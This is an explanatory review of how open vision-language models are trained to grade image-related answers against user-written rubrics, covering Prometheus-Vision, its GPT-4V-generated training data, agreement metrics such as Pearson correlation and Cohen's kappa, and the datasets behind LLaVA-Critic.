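# Training open vision-language models to grade responses against user-defined rubrics

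## What grading against a user's rubric involves

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about documents, and the answers are often several paragraphs long. An evaluator is a model that grades these answers. In rubric-based grading, it receives an image, an instruction, another model's response and a rubric, which is the user's own written grading standard. It then writes an explanation, called feedback, and gives a score. Several research groups train open evaluators (models that anyone can download and run) for this task.

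Long answers about images are hard to grade because the grader has to check them against both the instruction and the image. A response may describe the image accurately without doing what the instruction asked, or follow the instruction but describe things that aren't in the image. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR don't check for either problem, because they only measure how closely the words of a response match those of a reference answer.

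Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus-Vision*, illustrate the problem with a parody of the Mona Lisa that has a dachshund's head. The instruction asked for a detailed description. The response recognized the parody, named the painting and described the dog. The reference answer made much the same points in other words, so the response scored low on metrics that range from 0 to 1: 0.372 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, 0.326 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order, and 0.222 on METEOR, which also credits synonyms. Prometheus-Vision, the evaluator they trained, graded the same response on whether it understood the parody and compared it sensibly with the original. It gave 5 out of 5, citing the response's description of the dog's fur blending into the painted clothing. The metrics can also overrate a wrong response, since one that copied the reference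 answer but changed "dog" to "cat" would score higher than the accurate response on all three.

A text-only language model can grade on meaning instead of word overlap, but someone must first turn the picture into a caption, and the caption may be wrong. In another of the examples from Lee and colleagues, the response listed an envelope, printed papers, a Siemens cordless telephone and a power adapter. The caption, which a small open VLM had written, described a Samsung cell phone on a white sheet with a few papers and a charger. GPT-4, working from the caption, concluded that the response had made its objects up and gave it 1 out of 5. Prometheus-Vision had the photograph and gave 4. (GPT-4's feedback also refers to books on a bed, which do not appear in the printed caption, so the caption may not explain the whole error.)

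### Inputs, outputs and a complete rubric

Prometheus-Vision takes as input an image, an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer that would earn full marks. It writes feedback, then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The prompt tells the evaluator to assess the response "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". This is the hard part, because even a fluent, helpful response deserves a 2 if it lacks the quality the user asked about.

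The rubric in the telephone example has one criterion, which is whether the model can identify the objects in an image and explain what people use them for. A description defines each score.

| Score | What the response does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies no object correctly and shows no grasp of what the objects are for |
| 2 | Identifies very few objects and makes serious mistakes about their uses |
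| 3 | Identifies some objects, with a thin or only partly accurate account of their uses |
| 4 | Identifies most objects and explains their uses mostly correctly, with small slips or omissions |
| 5 | Identifies every object and explains its use accurately |

Even a careful rubric like this leaves some decisions to the evaluator. To distinguish "some" from "most", the evaluator has to work out how many objects are in the image. The criterion also combines naming objects with describing their uses, and the rubric doesn't specify which matters more. A response that names every object but gets half the uses wrong fits none of the five descriptions.

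The reference answer is optional in principle. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), the text-only predecessor, included one so that the evaluator could compare the response with a good solution instead of having to solve the task itself. But a reference answer makes it harder to test whether an evaluator can interpret images. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Prometheus-Vision gave a 2 to a long, plausible response that mistook a caricature of the industrialist Andrew Carnegie for Mark Twain. Because the reference answer named Carnegie, an evaluator could have found the mistake by comparing the two texts, without looking at the cartoon.

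### Scoring one response or comparing two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats for grading text chatbots, and researchers who work with images also use them. In single-answer scoring, the evaluator scores one response without comparing it to another. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses to the same instruction or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a reference solution. This can be combined with either of the other formats, and Prometheus-Vision combines it with single-answer scoring.

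Comparing every pair among 20 responses takes 190 judgments, while scoring them takes 20. A common way to reduce the number of comparisons is to compare each response with the same baseline. Scores may miss small differences between two good responses, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than comparisons do when the evaluator changes. To test the effect of references, they had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten math questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and in 3 when it had a reference solution. The drop is large, though the test covered only ten questions. GPT-4 could solve one of the misjudged problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown had misled it.

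*GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with vision, judges more accurately when it compares two options than when it scores each separately. Comparison helped on a task GPT-4V already did well, but made almost no difference on a harder one. The first task used 100 images, each with an accurate caption and a subtly false version that changed a detail such as a color or a number. GPT-4V agreed with people 95% of the time when it compared the captions directly, and 86% when it scored each separately and the higher score won. The second task was judging pairs of generated images. Agreement was 52.85% with comparison and 51.43% with separate scoring, a difference of one pair out of 70.

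*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added batch ranking, in which the evaluator orders a set of responses. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still tests its evaluators on scoring, pairwise comparison and batch ranking.

### One graded criterion or a list

A user can write one criterion with a description of every score, as in the table above, or a list of criteria for the evaluator to check separately. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) applies a related distinction from the education literature to model evaluators. A holistic rubric yields one overall score, while an analytic rubric yields a separate verdict on each criterion. Each criterion is binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels) or nominal (categories without an order, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long").

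The user may also weight the criteria. If the criteria are binary and all the weights are positive, the final score is the total weight of the criteria the response meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights, which lower the score when the evaluator finds a specified fault.

An example from *MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between formats. The benchmark has 420 questions about images, each with one to three specific criteria. One question asks the height of a woman photographed between the basketball players Yao Ming and Shaquille O'Neal. The criteria require an estimate based on visual comparison, an acknowledgment of the two players' heights, and a figure between 165 and 175 cm. One answer gave her height as about 3 feet. The other noted that she stood between two tall men and estimated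 "around 5 feet or less".

GPT-4V compared the two answers and reasonably preferred the second. Yet 5 feet is 152 cm, outside the permitted range, and neither answer says who the men are or how tall they are. A checklist would have shown that even the preferred answer was poor. If a user gave the three criteria weights of 1, 1 and 3, the second answer would earn 0.2 out of 1, since it arguably meets the first criterion, and the first answer would earn nothing.

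These criteria also give the evaluator part of the answer, as a reference answer would. "Between 165 and 175 cm" is a fact about this one photograph, whereas the rubric on objects and their uses could apply to thousands of photographs and contains no facts about any of them. When comparing two systems described as grading "against a rubric", it helps to check how much of the answer each rubric gives away.

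### Where the idea came from, and why people want open evaluators

By the autumn of 2023, researchers routinely used GPT-4 to grade text. Kim and colleagues had three complaints. OpenAI did not disclose how the model worked, so outsiders could not inspect it. OpenAI could also change the model at any time, so a result might not be reproducible a month later. Finally, GPT-4 was expensive. Kim and colleagues estimated that using it to grade four model variants at four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000. In response, they trained Prometheus, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on feedback written by GPT-4. Prometheus took the user's rubric and a reference answer as part of its input.

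Work on grading responses about images followed within months. In November 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-4V as a general evaluator, and Ge and colleagues used it to compare 21 VLMs under criteria written for each question. Lee and colleagues then extended the Prometheus design to images by training an open VLM on the Perception Collection, a set of graded responses that GPT-4V had generated. They described earlier visual evaluation, including MLLM-Bench, as limited to coarse criteria such as helpfulness and relevance. That description does not fit MLLM-Bench's criteria about the woman's height, but they cite the benchmark under a different title and may have read an earlier version.

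The worry about model versions has held up best. Microsoft's cloud service offered GPT-4V as a "vision-preview" model, which Microsoft scheduled for replacement by GPT-4o from March 2025, according to its *model retirements* page. Developers using OpenAI's own service got "model not found" errors, and the forum user merefield (2025), in *Has GPT-4 Vision Preview been replaced or removed?*, suggested switching to GPT-4o. Nobody can now rerun the grading that produced Prometheus-Vision's training data on the original service. Announced withdrawals at least give users time to prepare, with three months' notice for some models on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. Unannounced changes are worse, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large study of text evaluators, warns that hosted models drift as providers update them, "sometimes silently".

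Cost is now a weaker, or at least more complicated, argument for open models. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini-3-Flash cost a fifth to a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked three research systems in the same order. Open models also cost money to run; Lee and colleagues used eight data-center GPUs.

A fixed copy of the model can still give the same response different scores on different runs if it samples its wording at random, as Prometheus-Vision does in Lee and colleagues' setup. Anyone who wants repeatable results therefore has to record the sampling settings too. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies that use model evaluators, lists the version, settings, cost, and date of access as details to report, along with an open alternative if the evaluator is proprietary.

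An open evaluator also cannot simply replace a proprietary one. *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) reports a benchmark graded twice, once by Gemini 3.8 Flash and once by an open model running locally. The main conclusions held under both, but the open model accepted 62.0% of responses where Gemini accepted 36.8%, and one of the nine systems moved from last place under Gemini to fourth under the open model.

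### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test an evaluator by comparing its grades with human grades. Lee and colleagues also compared Prometheus-Vision's grades with GPT-4V's, but high agreement between them shows only that the two models grade similarly. Most papers use some of the following measures.

Pearson correlation asks how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x and y are the two graders' scores and x̄ and ȳ their averages, then

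r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, with tied items sharing an average rank. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both graders put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.60 means that the graders agree on the order of 80% of pairs and disagree on 20% (*Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*). The tau-b variant adjusts for ties.

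Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the response that people prefer. It can change a lot depending on how ties are treated. Chen and colleagues report 63.6% for GPT-4V with ties included and 77.3% without them. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) counts ties and unreadable outputs as errors. Chen and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4V does better on pairs than on single scores, where they report a Pearson correlation of 0.490. But a correlation and an accuracy are on different scales, so the gap between them cannot support that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is more useful here because it expresses both formats as agreement on the same pairs.

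Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement after an allowance for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of identical grades, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. Pₑ can be large. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the models closest to human raters gave the same rating as people 79% of the time, yet kappa between people and models was only 0.34 to 0.44. These figures imply that Pₑ was at least 62%. For ordered scores, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing 1 with 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing 4 with 5.

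These measures can give very different results. For example, people might score five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the evaluator scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.97 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.95 |
| Pairwise accuracy, counting the evaluator's tie as an error | 9 of 10 pairs |
| Scores within one point | 5 of 5 |
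| Exact matches | 1 of 5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 |
| Kappa with squared weights | 0.80 |

The evaluator raises each score by one point unless it is already at the top of the scale. This barely lowers the correlation, because subtracting the averages removes a constant shift. Plain kappa is exactly zero because only one score in five matches, which is the rate expected by chance.

Real evaluators behave like this. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations. On the four criteria with ordered levels, it matched the reference label exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85% to 93%. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 text models as graders of factual accuracy. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with human grades, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

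How much the shift matters depends on what the user does with the grades. In the example above, someone ranking five models by quality would lose only the order of the top two. Someone who keeps every response that scores 4 or more would keep three, instead of the two the human graders would have kept.

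## Building a dataset of rubrics, reference answers and graded responses

An evaluator learns the difference between a 3 and a 4 from its training examples, so the examples must include responses of every quality, graded under many different rubrics. Existing collections rarely do. Kim and colleagues had this problem when they trained a comparison model on FLASK, a set of chatbot answers graded on 12 broad rubrics such as factuality and readability. The scores were so skewed toward 5 that keeping an equal number at each level left only 30,000 of the 67,500 graded responses.

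The comparison model's results also suggest that 12 rubrics are too few. On test items with 50 new rubrics, its scores correlated with the labels at 0.454, compared with 0.860 for the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus, which was trained on 1,000 rubrics. But Prometheus also had more than three times as many training examples, and the test items came from the same process as its training data. On two outside question sets, the gap in correlation with GPT-4's scores was smaller. The comparison model reached 0.307 on Vicuna Bench and 0.417 on MT-Bench, while Prometheus reached 0.466 and 0.473. On held-out FLASK items, the comparison model did better. More varied rubrics probably help, but by much less than the gap between 0.454 and 0.860 suggests.

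Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write nearly everything in their dataset, including the rubrics, the instructions, and responses meant to deserve a particular score. This made the data varied and spread the scores evenly. Lee and colleagues built the Perception Collection the same way, with GPT-4V as the teacher model (the stronger model whose outputs serve as training data).

| Component | Calculation | Total |
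|---|---|---|
| Images | | 5,000 |
| Rubrics | 5,000 × 3 | 15,000 |
| Instructions, each with a reference answer | 15,000 × 2 | 30,000 |
| Responses, each with feedback and a score | 30,000 × 5 | 150,000 |

Every instruction has one response for each score from 1 to 5, so there are 30,000 examples of each score. An uneven mix could teach the evaluator to favor the most common score. People wrote only the 50 initial rubrics. GPT-4V generated the rest of the text in at least 200,000 calls, counting one for each image's set of rubrics, one to check each rubric, one for each instruction with its reference answer, and one for each graded response.

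The Perception Collection, by Lee and colleagues, has fifteen times as many rubrics as its text-only predecessor, but only ten graded responses per rubric, spread over two instructions about the same image. Kim and colleagues made 100 per rubric for the earlier dataset, spread over 20 instructions.

### From 50 rubrics to 15,000

Lee and colleagues first took 50 images and wrote an instruction and a rubric for each. They divided the rubrics into a general-purpose group and a specialist group, and expanded each separately. To do this, they gave GPT-4V an image, with four of the hand-written rubrics as examples, and had it write three new ones. They asked for criteria that people in various settings or industries might find practical, and that concerned something a person could judge by looking at the image. Common keywords include "environmental" and "social" in the general group, and "scientific"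 and "anatomical" in the specialist group.

Each new rubric had to suit its image, since a rubric about anatomical accuracy is useless for a photograph of a parked car. The next prompt therefore showed GPT-4V the image with one of the new rubrics and asked for a single word, "align" or "misalign". If GPT-4V answered "misalign", another prompt asked it to rewrite the rubric to fit the image better. This repeated until each image had three rubrics that passed.

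The photograph of the telephone and papers from the previous section shows how little this check covers. It comes from Perception-Bench, the test set that Lee and colleagues made with the same procedure, so it can stand in for a training image. Its rubric is for grading whether a model can name the objects and explain their uses. The rubric fits the photograph, but nothing in the process tests whether two graders would draw the line between "some" and "most" in the same place. GPT-4V was also checking its own work, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many rubrics it rejected, so it's hard to know whether the cycle improved the rubrics much.

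Kim and colleagues used their second step differently, having GPT-4 paraphrase each new text rubric it wrote so that the evaluator would learn to recognize the same standard in other words. The account of the Perception Collection includes no such step. Users won't phrase their rubrics the way GPT-4V does, and paraphrases would have been a simple way to prepare the evaluator for that.

### Instructions that need the image

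In the third stage, GPT-4V starts from a rubric and writes two questions to suit it. Users usually work in the opposite order, starting with a question and then deciding how to grade the answers. Starting from the rubric ensures that it applies to the questions. As Kim and colleagues point out, a rubric about whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss is irrelevant to a math problem.

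The prompt requires instructions that nobody could answer without seeing the image. Lee and colleagues show why with a question about a photograph of a bowl of ramen, which asked how a new flavor or topping would change the dish. LLaVA-RLHF, an open VLM, made five general points about things like taste, variety and nutrition, all of which it could have written without the photograph. The reference answer suggested adding a soft-boiled egg, whose yolk would go well with the chili sauce and the pork. GPT-4, grading from a caption as is usual for the LLaVA-Bench benchmark, gave the generic answer 9 and the reference answer 8 because the generic answer was broader. Training on many questions like this would teach an evaluator to ignore the image.

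Another rule is that a person answering the instruction should not notice that a rubric exists. Lee and colleagues don't explain why, but two reasons are plausible. Real users seldom put their grading standard in the question. And if the question spells out the standard, the evaluator can use that and ignore the rubric.

But the prompt also requires the criterion to be the main thing a person needs in order to answer, and the two rules conflict. The instruction for the telephone photograph is to explain how one might use the objects in daily life and what purpose they serve, then describe each item "in the context of its typical functionality". The rubric is about naming objects and explaining their "functionality or use-case", most of which anyone could guess from the instruction.

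Kim and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter version of the text-only Prometheus without rubrics. Its correlation with the labels fell from 0.860 to 0.837 on test items that reused the training rubrics, from 0.847 to 0.745 on items with new rubrics, and from 0.457 to 0.355 on Vicuna Bench, where people had written rubrics for existing questions. The rubric therefore helps, especially away from the training data, but the evaluator keeps much of its correlation using only its other inputs.

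The structure of the Perception Collection makes this worse. Each instruction belongs to one rubric and each response has one score, so no response is graded under two rubrics. The evaluator therefore gets no examples of the same answer earning a 5 for accuracy and a 2 for tone. An evaluator that ignored the rubric and graded general quality could do quite well on this data. This flaw seems avoidable, since every image already had three rubrics and GPT-4V could have graded some responses under all of them.

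### Reference answers written by the teacher

GPT-4V is given the rubric and writes the instruction and reference answer in a single output. The answer must deserve a score of 5 and be as detailed as possible, unless the rubric is about brevity. It should also read like a normal answer from a well-prompted GPT-4. Answers that get full marks in this dataset therefore have a particular style, with several paragraphs, a list or a step-by-step argument.

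The reference answer strongly affects the trained evaluator's performance. When Kim and colleagues trained the smaller Prometheus without it, the correlation fell from 0.860 to 0.642 on familiar rubrics and from 0.847 to 0.626 on new ones. Removing the rubric or the written feedback lowered the correlation less.

A reference answer may also let the evaluator grade a response without looking at the image, as in the example of the Carnegie cartoon. The ban on instructions that a person could answer without the image doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the model that answers. On Perception-Bench, Lee and colleagues gave the text-only Prometheus a caption from LLaVA-1.5, a small open VLM, in place of the image. At seven billion parameters, its scores had a correlation of 0.723 with GPT-4V's, slightly above the 0.700 of Prometheus-Vision, which had the image. At 13 billion, Prometheus-Vision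 was ahead, with 0.832 to the text-only model's 0.705. A grader can therefore agree fairly well with GPT-4V on Perception-Bench using a reference answer and a mediocre caption, though these figures don't prove that the smaller Prometheus-Vision ignored its images.

### Writing a response to a requested score

In the last stage, GPT-4V receives the image, the instruction, the rubric, the reference answer and a target score from 1 to 5. It writes a response that would earn that score, followed by feedback explaining why. It does this five times for each instruction. The response for a score of 5 is a second full-mark answer, separate from the reference.

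The table outlines invented responses for the telephone photograph to show what the task involves, because Lee and colleagues didn't print the five originals.

| Requested score | What GPT-4V might write |
|---|---|
| 5 | Names the envelope, papers, telephone and power adapter, and explains each one accurately |
| 4 | Names all four, but says that the adapter connects the telephone to the phone line |
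| 3 | Names the telephone and papers, and says little more than that they are useful in an office |
| 2 | Names the papers, but takes the telephone for a television remote and explains how to change channels |
| 1 | Describes a stapler, a mug and a lamp |

All five responses must have the same number of sentences as the reference answer. Otherwise the better responses would probably be longer, and the evaluator could learn to score by length. They also can't use the rubric's keywords, because a full-mark response that repeatedly mentioned the "functionality" of each object would be easy to recognize by its vocabulary. The feedback has to discuss the particular response in detail instead of copying the description of the score.

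The length rule makes it hard to write low-scoring responses for rubrics about brevity. A reference answer for such a rubric should be short, and the response that deserves a 1 must have the same number of sentences, so it can't fail in the most obvious way, by rambling on for several paragraphs. GPT-4V has to make the response bad in a less natural way, such as with very long sentences, or write one that deserves more than the 1 it is labeled with.

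The last two stages also depend on GPT-4V interpreting the image correctly. When GPT-4V was itself being evaluated on the telephone instruction, it described a cordless landline. Prometheus-Vision's feedback faulted the response for not calling it a mobile phone, so one of the two models must be wrong. In the training data, GPT-4V writes the reference answer, the flawed responses and the feedback, so there is no independent check on its interpretation of the image. If its reference answer mistakes a mobile phone for a landline, the data may teach the evaluator to mark down a response that identifies the phone correctly.

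### What the authors checked

Lee and colleagues tested the variety of their rubrics by computing the ROUGE-L word overlap between the descriptions of every pair. The average was 0.31, which rules out a dataset in which GPT-4V wrote the same few rubrics over and over. But the average could still miss a good deal of repetition on a smaller scale, because 15,000 rubrics make about 112 million pairs. If every rubric had ten near-copies, the copies would account for fewer than one pair in a thousand. ROUGE-L also misses rubrics that describe the same criterion in different words. The similarity between each rubric and its closest neighbor would have been more informative.

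Lee and colleagues also checked that the descriptions of the five scores become more favorable as the scores rise. A small sentiment classifier rated each description from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and on average the low scores had negative descriptions and the high scores positive ones. This check can reveal jumbled levels, or levels that all sound alike, if many rubrics have them. But a classifier can get the order right from words such as "fails" and "excellent". The telephone rubric contains both words, and its middle levels are still hard to tell apart. They conclude from the rising sentiment that an evaluator trained on the data can score clearly and effectively, but the check is far too weak to support that.

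The response lengths were about even across the five scores, with an average of 417 words. This check does suit its purpose, because if length doesn't predict the score in training, the evaluator can't learn from these examples that longer is better. Other features could still predict the score, such as vaguer wording in the weaker responses, and none of the reported statistics would reveal them. Lee and colleagues also found that Prometheus-Vision agreed less well with GPT-4V on benchmarks with short answers, which they attribute to the long responses in the training data.

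To show that the rubrics in Perception-Bench are new, Lee and colleagues compared them with the training rubrics and found an average ROUGE-L of 0.29. Their project page describes the benchmark as having 500 items with one rubric each. This average has the same weakness as the 0.31, but here it is more serious. If every one of the 500 test rubrics had an exact copy among the 15,000 training rubrics, the average over all pairs would rise by less than 0.0001, because each copy would be only one comparison in 15,000. The similar averages do show that the test rubrics resemble the training rubrics about as much as the training rubrics resemble each other, as one would expect if the same model wrote both from similar prompts. Good results on Perception-Bench are therefore weak evidence about rubrics that a user writes from scratch.

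Lee and colleagues also present Perception-Bench as a harder test for ordinary VLMs. LLaVA-RLHF scored 0.14 points below GPT-4V on LLaVA-Bench and 1.43 points below it on Perception-Bench. They link the wider gap to the more complex instructions. That may be right, but the comparison somewhat favored GPT-4V, because it also wrote the reference answers, and the graders were GPT-4V itself and a model trained on its outputs.

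### Where the images came from

The 5,000 images come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures. Lee and colleagues don't say how many came from each, but they do say that the collection leans heavily toward real-world images and has few charts, diagrams and other text-heavy images. MMMU has many of those, so most of the images were probably COCO photographs.

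Prometheus-Vision matched human scores less closely on VisIT-Bench, which has more text-rich images, than on LLaVA-Bench or Perception-Bench. Lee and colleagues give two possible reasons: the training data has few such images, and the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, the model they started from, is limited. They didn't train a version with more charts, so the results don't show whether either or both are responsible. Either way, anyone grading answers about invoices or scientific figures has reason to be cautious.

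Using MMMU images raises a different problem, because other researchers use MMMU to measure VLMs. The Perception Collection is public, and a developer who adds it to a model's training data also adds MMMU images and GPT-4V's detailed answers to questions about them. This is milder than training on the test, because the questions aren't MMMU's own, but it could still raise the model's MMMU score. The same problem arises when an evaluator trained on the collection grades answers to MMMU questions, since its training data may include the same images.

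### Requested scores as labels

Lee and colleagues told GPT-4V what score to aim for in each training response, and they used that number as the response's score. In their procedure, no person or model grades the finished response without knowing that number. They checked by hand the rubrics and reference answers they added to their test benchmarks, but their January 2024 preprint reports no human check of the training scores.

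For text, there is some evidence of how far a requested score can be from a measured one. Kim and colleagues built a test set, Feedback Bench, from responses that GPT-4 had written to requested scores, and then had GPT-4 grade them. Its grades had a correlation of 0.74 with the requested scores, and the correlations for two other versions of GPT-4 were between 0.73 and 0.75. Some of the shortfall is inconsistency, since GPT-4 doesn't always give the same response the same grade twice. But when it graded answers from real chatbots several times, its scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 with each other, depending on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a score and grading afterwards are different tasks, and that the resulting scores agree less well.

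A correlation of 0.74 still means that the requested scores are roughly right. If both sets of scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, their typical (root-mean-square) difference would be about one point. Scores this accurate can separate very good responses from very bad ones, but they can't teach a model to reliably tell a 3 from a 4. Lee and colleagues report no equivalent figure for GPT-4V, and it can't be calculated from Perception-Bench, because VLMs wrote the responses in its tests without a target score. There is little reason to expect a better match with images, since GPT-4V can misread the picture as well as misjudge the quality.

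The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the five responses are in the right order of quality. GPT-4V writes each one from a separate prompt that includes the reference answer but none of the other four, so a response written to score 3 could easily turn out better than the one written to score 4. Showing a grader the two side by side would catch many of these cases.

Prometheus predicted the requested scores better than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of 0.86. Kim and colleagues consider this natural because Prometheus had trained on the same kind of data. Prometheus had presumably learned more about how the rubrics relate to the scores, but it may also have learned how GPT-4 writes when asked for a response that deserves a 2, which wouldn't help it grade responses from anyone else. On benchmarks with answers from real chatbots, its correlation with GPT-4's grades fell to about 0.47. Kim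 and colleagues suggest that this happened because the questions there are shorter and simpler. The change in who wrote the responses could also have caused the drop, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Random errors in the labels would partly cancel out over 150,000 examples, but a consistent error would not. For example, GPT-4V was trained to be helpful, so it might struggle to write a bad response and produce one that deserves a 3 when the prompt calls for a 2. The evaluator would then learn to grade too harshly. When people preferred GPT-4's feedback to that of the text-only Prometheus, their main stated reason was that Prometheus was too critical. Kim and colleagues attributed this to its specialization in evaluation. Labels that are too low would have the same effect, though nobody has shown that they were the cause.

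Because GPT-4V deliberately writes the flaw as well as the explanation, its feedback can name the fault exactly, whereas a grader who comes to the response fresh might miss it. But the feedback never records a search for errors, because the verdict is settled before GPT-4V writes the explanation. The evaluator trained on this feedback has to reach a verdict without being given one. The flaws are also limited to those GPT-4V generates. A small VLM that miscounts people or misreads a label can't detect those mistakes, and GPT-4V may not imitate them convincingly.

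Grading the responses afterwards would help, for instance by keeping only those whose grade matches the requested score, although GPT-4V's grades can also be wrong. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a response explained how a motorized shopping cart helps people with limited mobility. GPT-4V gave it 4 out of 5, partly because it hadn't discussed whether the seat was adjustable, "if visible in the image". A sample of human grades would have shown how often the requested scores and GPT-4V's grades were wrong. *LLaVA-Critic* (2025) credits Prometheus-Vision as the first VLM trained to grade by criteria that users design, but LLaVA-Critic's own training examples are built around responses from existing models, with whatever mistakes those models made.

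## Graded examples from real models, human preferences and self-training

Researchers can grade responses that models have already given, instead of asking a teacher model to write a response that deserves a particular score, such as 2. The score is then based on the finished text, but it can still be wrong, and the likely errors depend on whether a teacher model, a person or the evaluator itself assigns it.

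### Labels for real responses

For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 82,400 instructions about images and had at least four VLMs, picked at random from a pool of 12, respond to each one. GPT-4V, acting as the teacher, rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether it matches the image) and ethics, and explained its ratings. To save money, they had GPT-4V rate all the responses to an instruction on all three aspects in one prompt, which cost about $0.004.

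To check the labels, Li and colleagues had people compare 200 pairs of responses. GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4V had misjudged what was in the picture. Its errors may be more harmful in training than people's, because a single model can misread the same kind of image every time.

The scores for helpfulness and visual faithfulness also had almost the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness scores influenced the faithfulness scores. An evaluator trained on these ratings could learn to treat helpful responses as accurate. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models it rated, and it gave its own responses an average of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the next best model. It was probably the best of the group, but its ratings of itself aren't a reliable measure of how much better it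 was.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, paid for human labels instead. Their dataset, LLaVA-RLHF, has 10,000 preferences and cost $3,000. Crowdworkers saw two responses from the same model and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, meaning claims that the image doesn't support. They considered helpfulness only if the two tied. The label's meaning is clear but narrow, because a useful response with one small error loses to an error-free response that barely answers the question.

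A preference also doesn't identify what was wrong with the losing response. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) add in *RLHF-V* that people often can't agree on an overall winner when each response has its own strengths and mistakes, and they instead had annotators rewrite only the segments that were wrong about the image. The average response had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes. Each original response is paired with its corrected version. The two share most of their wording, so an evaluator can't rely much on length or style to tell them apart. These pairs are good for training an evaluator to check facts, but they don't cover tone, organization or any other quality a user might put in a rubric.

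### LLaVA-Critic's 113,000 examples

The *LLaVA-Critic* team combined all three collections with new grades from GPT-4o. The resulting dataset covers 46,000 images.

| Examples | Number | Who decided the score or preference |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses | 72,782 | GPT-4o |
| Pairs from VLFeedback | 20,000 | GPT-4V |
| Ties from VLFeedback | 5,000 | GPT-4V |
| Pairs from LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Crowdworkers |
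| Pairs from RLHF-V | 5,700 | Annotators who corrected the worse response |

People decided about 15,000 of the labels, or 13%. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for all of the examples.

For the single-answer examples, the team chose 18,915 questions about images from eight public datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to medical images and text-heavy documents. It took responses to these questions from VLFeedback, put each into a grading prompt, and had GPT-4o return a score and a justification. If the prompt called for a reference answer, GPT-4o wrote that too.

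One example uses a photograph of a miniature train in a park. The response described four red cars traveling along a track, with potted plants nearby. The feedback was that this was generally accurate, but that the train was standing still and the response left out a building and a wooden fence. The response scored 85. In a paired example about the same photograph, another response lost because it counted six cars, the sort of mistake VLMs make without being prompted to.

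The team kept only the VLFeedback pairs in which the two responses' average ratings differed by more than 0.6. If the ratings are whole numbers, the totals across the three aspects must differ by at least two points. This filter removes many pairs that GPT-4V could easily have ranked in the wrong order, but it also removes the close calls that an evaluator most needs to practice. The 5,000 ties, whose ratings were identical on every aspect, restore some of these close calls.

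GPT-4o wrote the reasons for the pairs after the preference was fixed, so if a crowdworker had chosen the wrong response, GPT-4o still had to justify that choice. The feedback in the Perception Collection has the same problem.

The dataset's main weakness for rubric-based grading is its small range of criteria. The grading prompts for single responses come from seven benchmarks, and two, LLaVA-in-the-Wild and LLaVA-Wilder, account for nearly half of the examples. The Perception Collection, by contrast, has 15,000 rubrics. An evaluator can more or less memorize seven prompts without learning to follow new ones closely.

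For the pairs, the team wrote 30 templates and assigned one to each pair at random. One of the two published templates lists five criteria: accuracy about objects, relationships and attributes, plus helpfulness and ethics. The other only asks for a professional assessment with detailed reasons. Since the preference was there before the template, it can't depend on the criteria, and an evaluator trained on these pairs may learn that the criteria don't affect the answer. (The longer template also tells the evaluator to compare each response with a "ground truth answer", but has no place to put one.)

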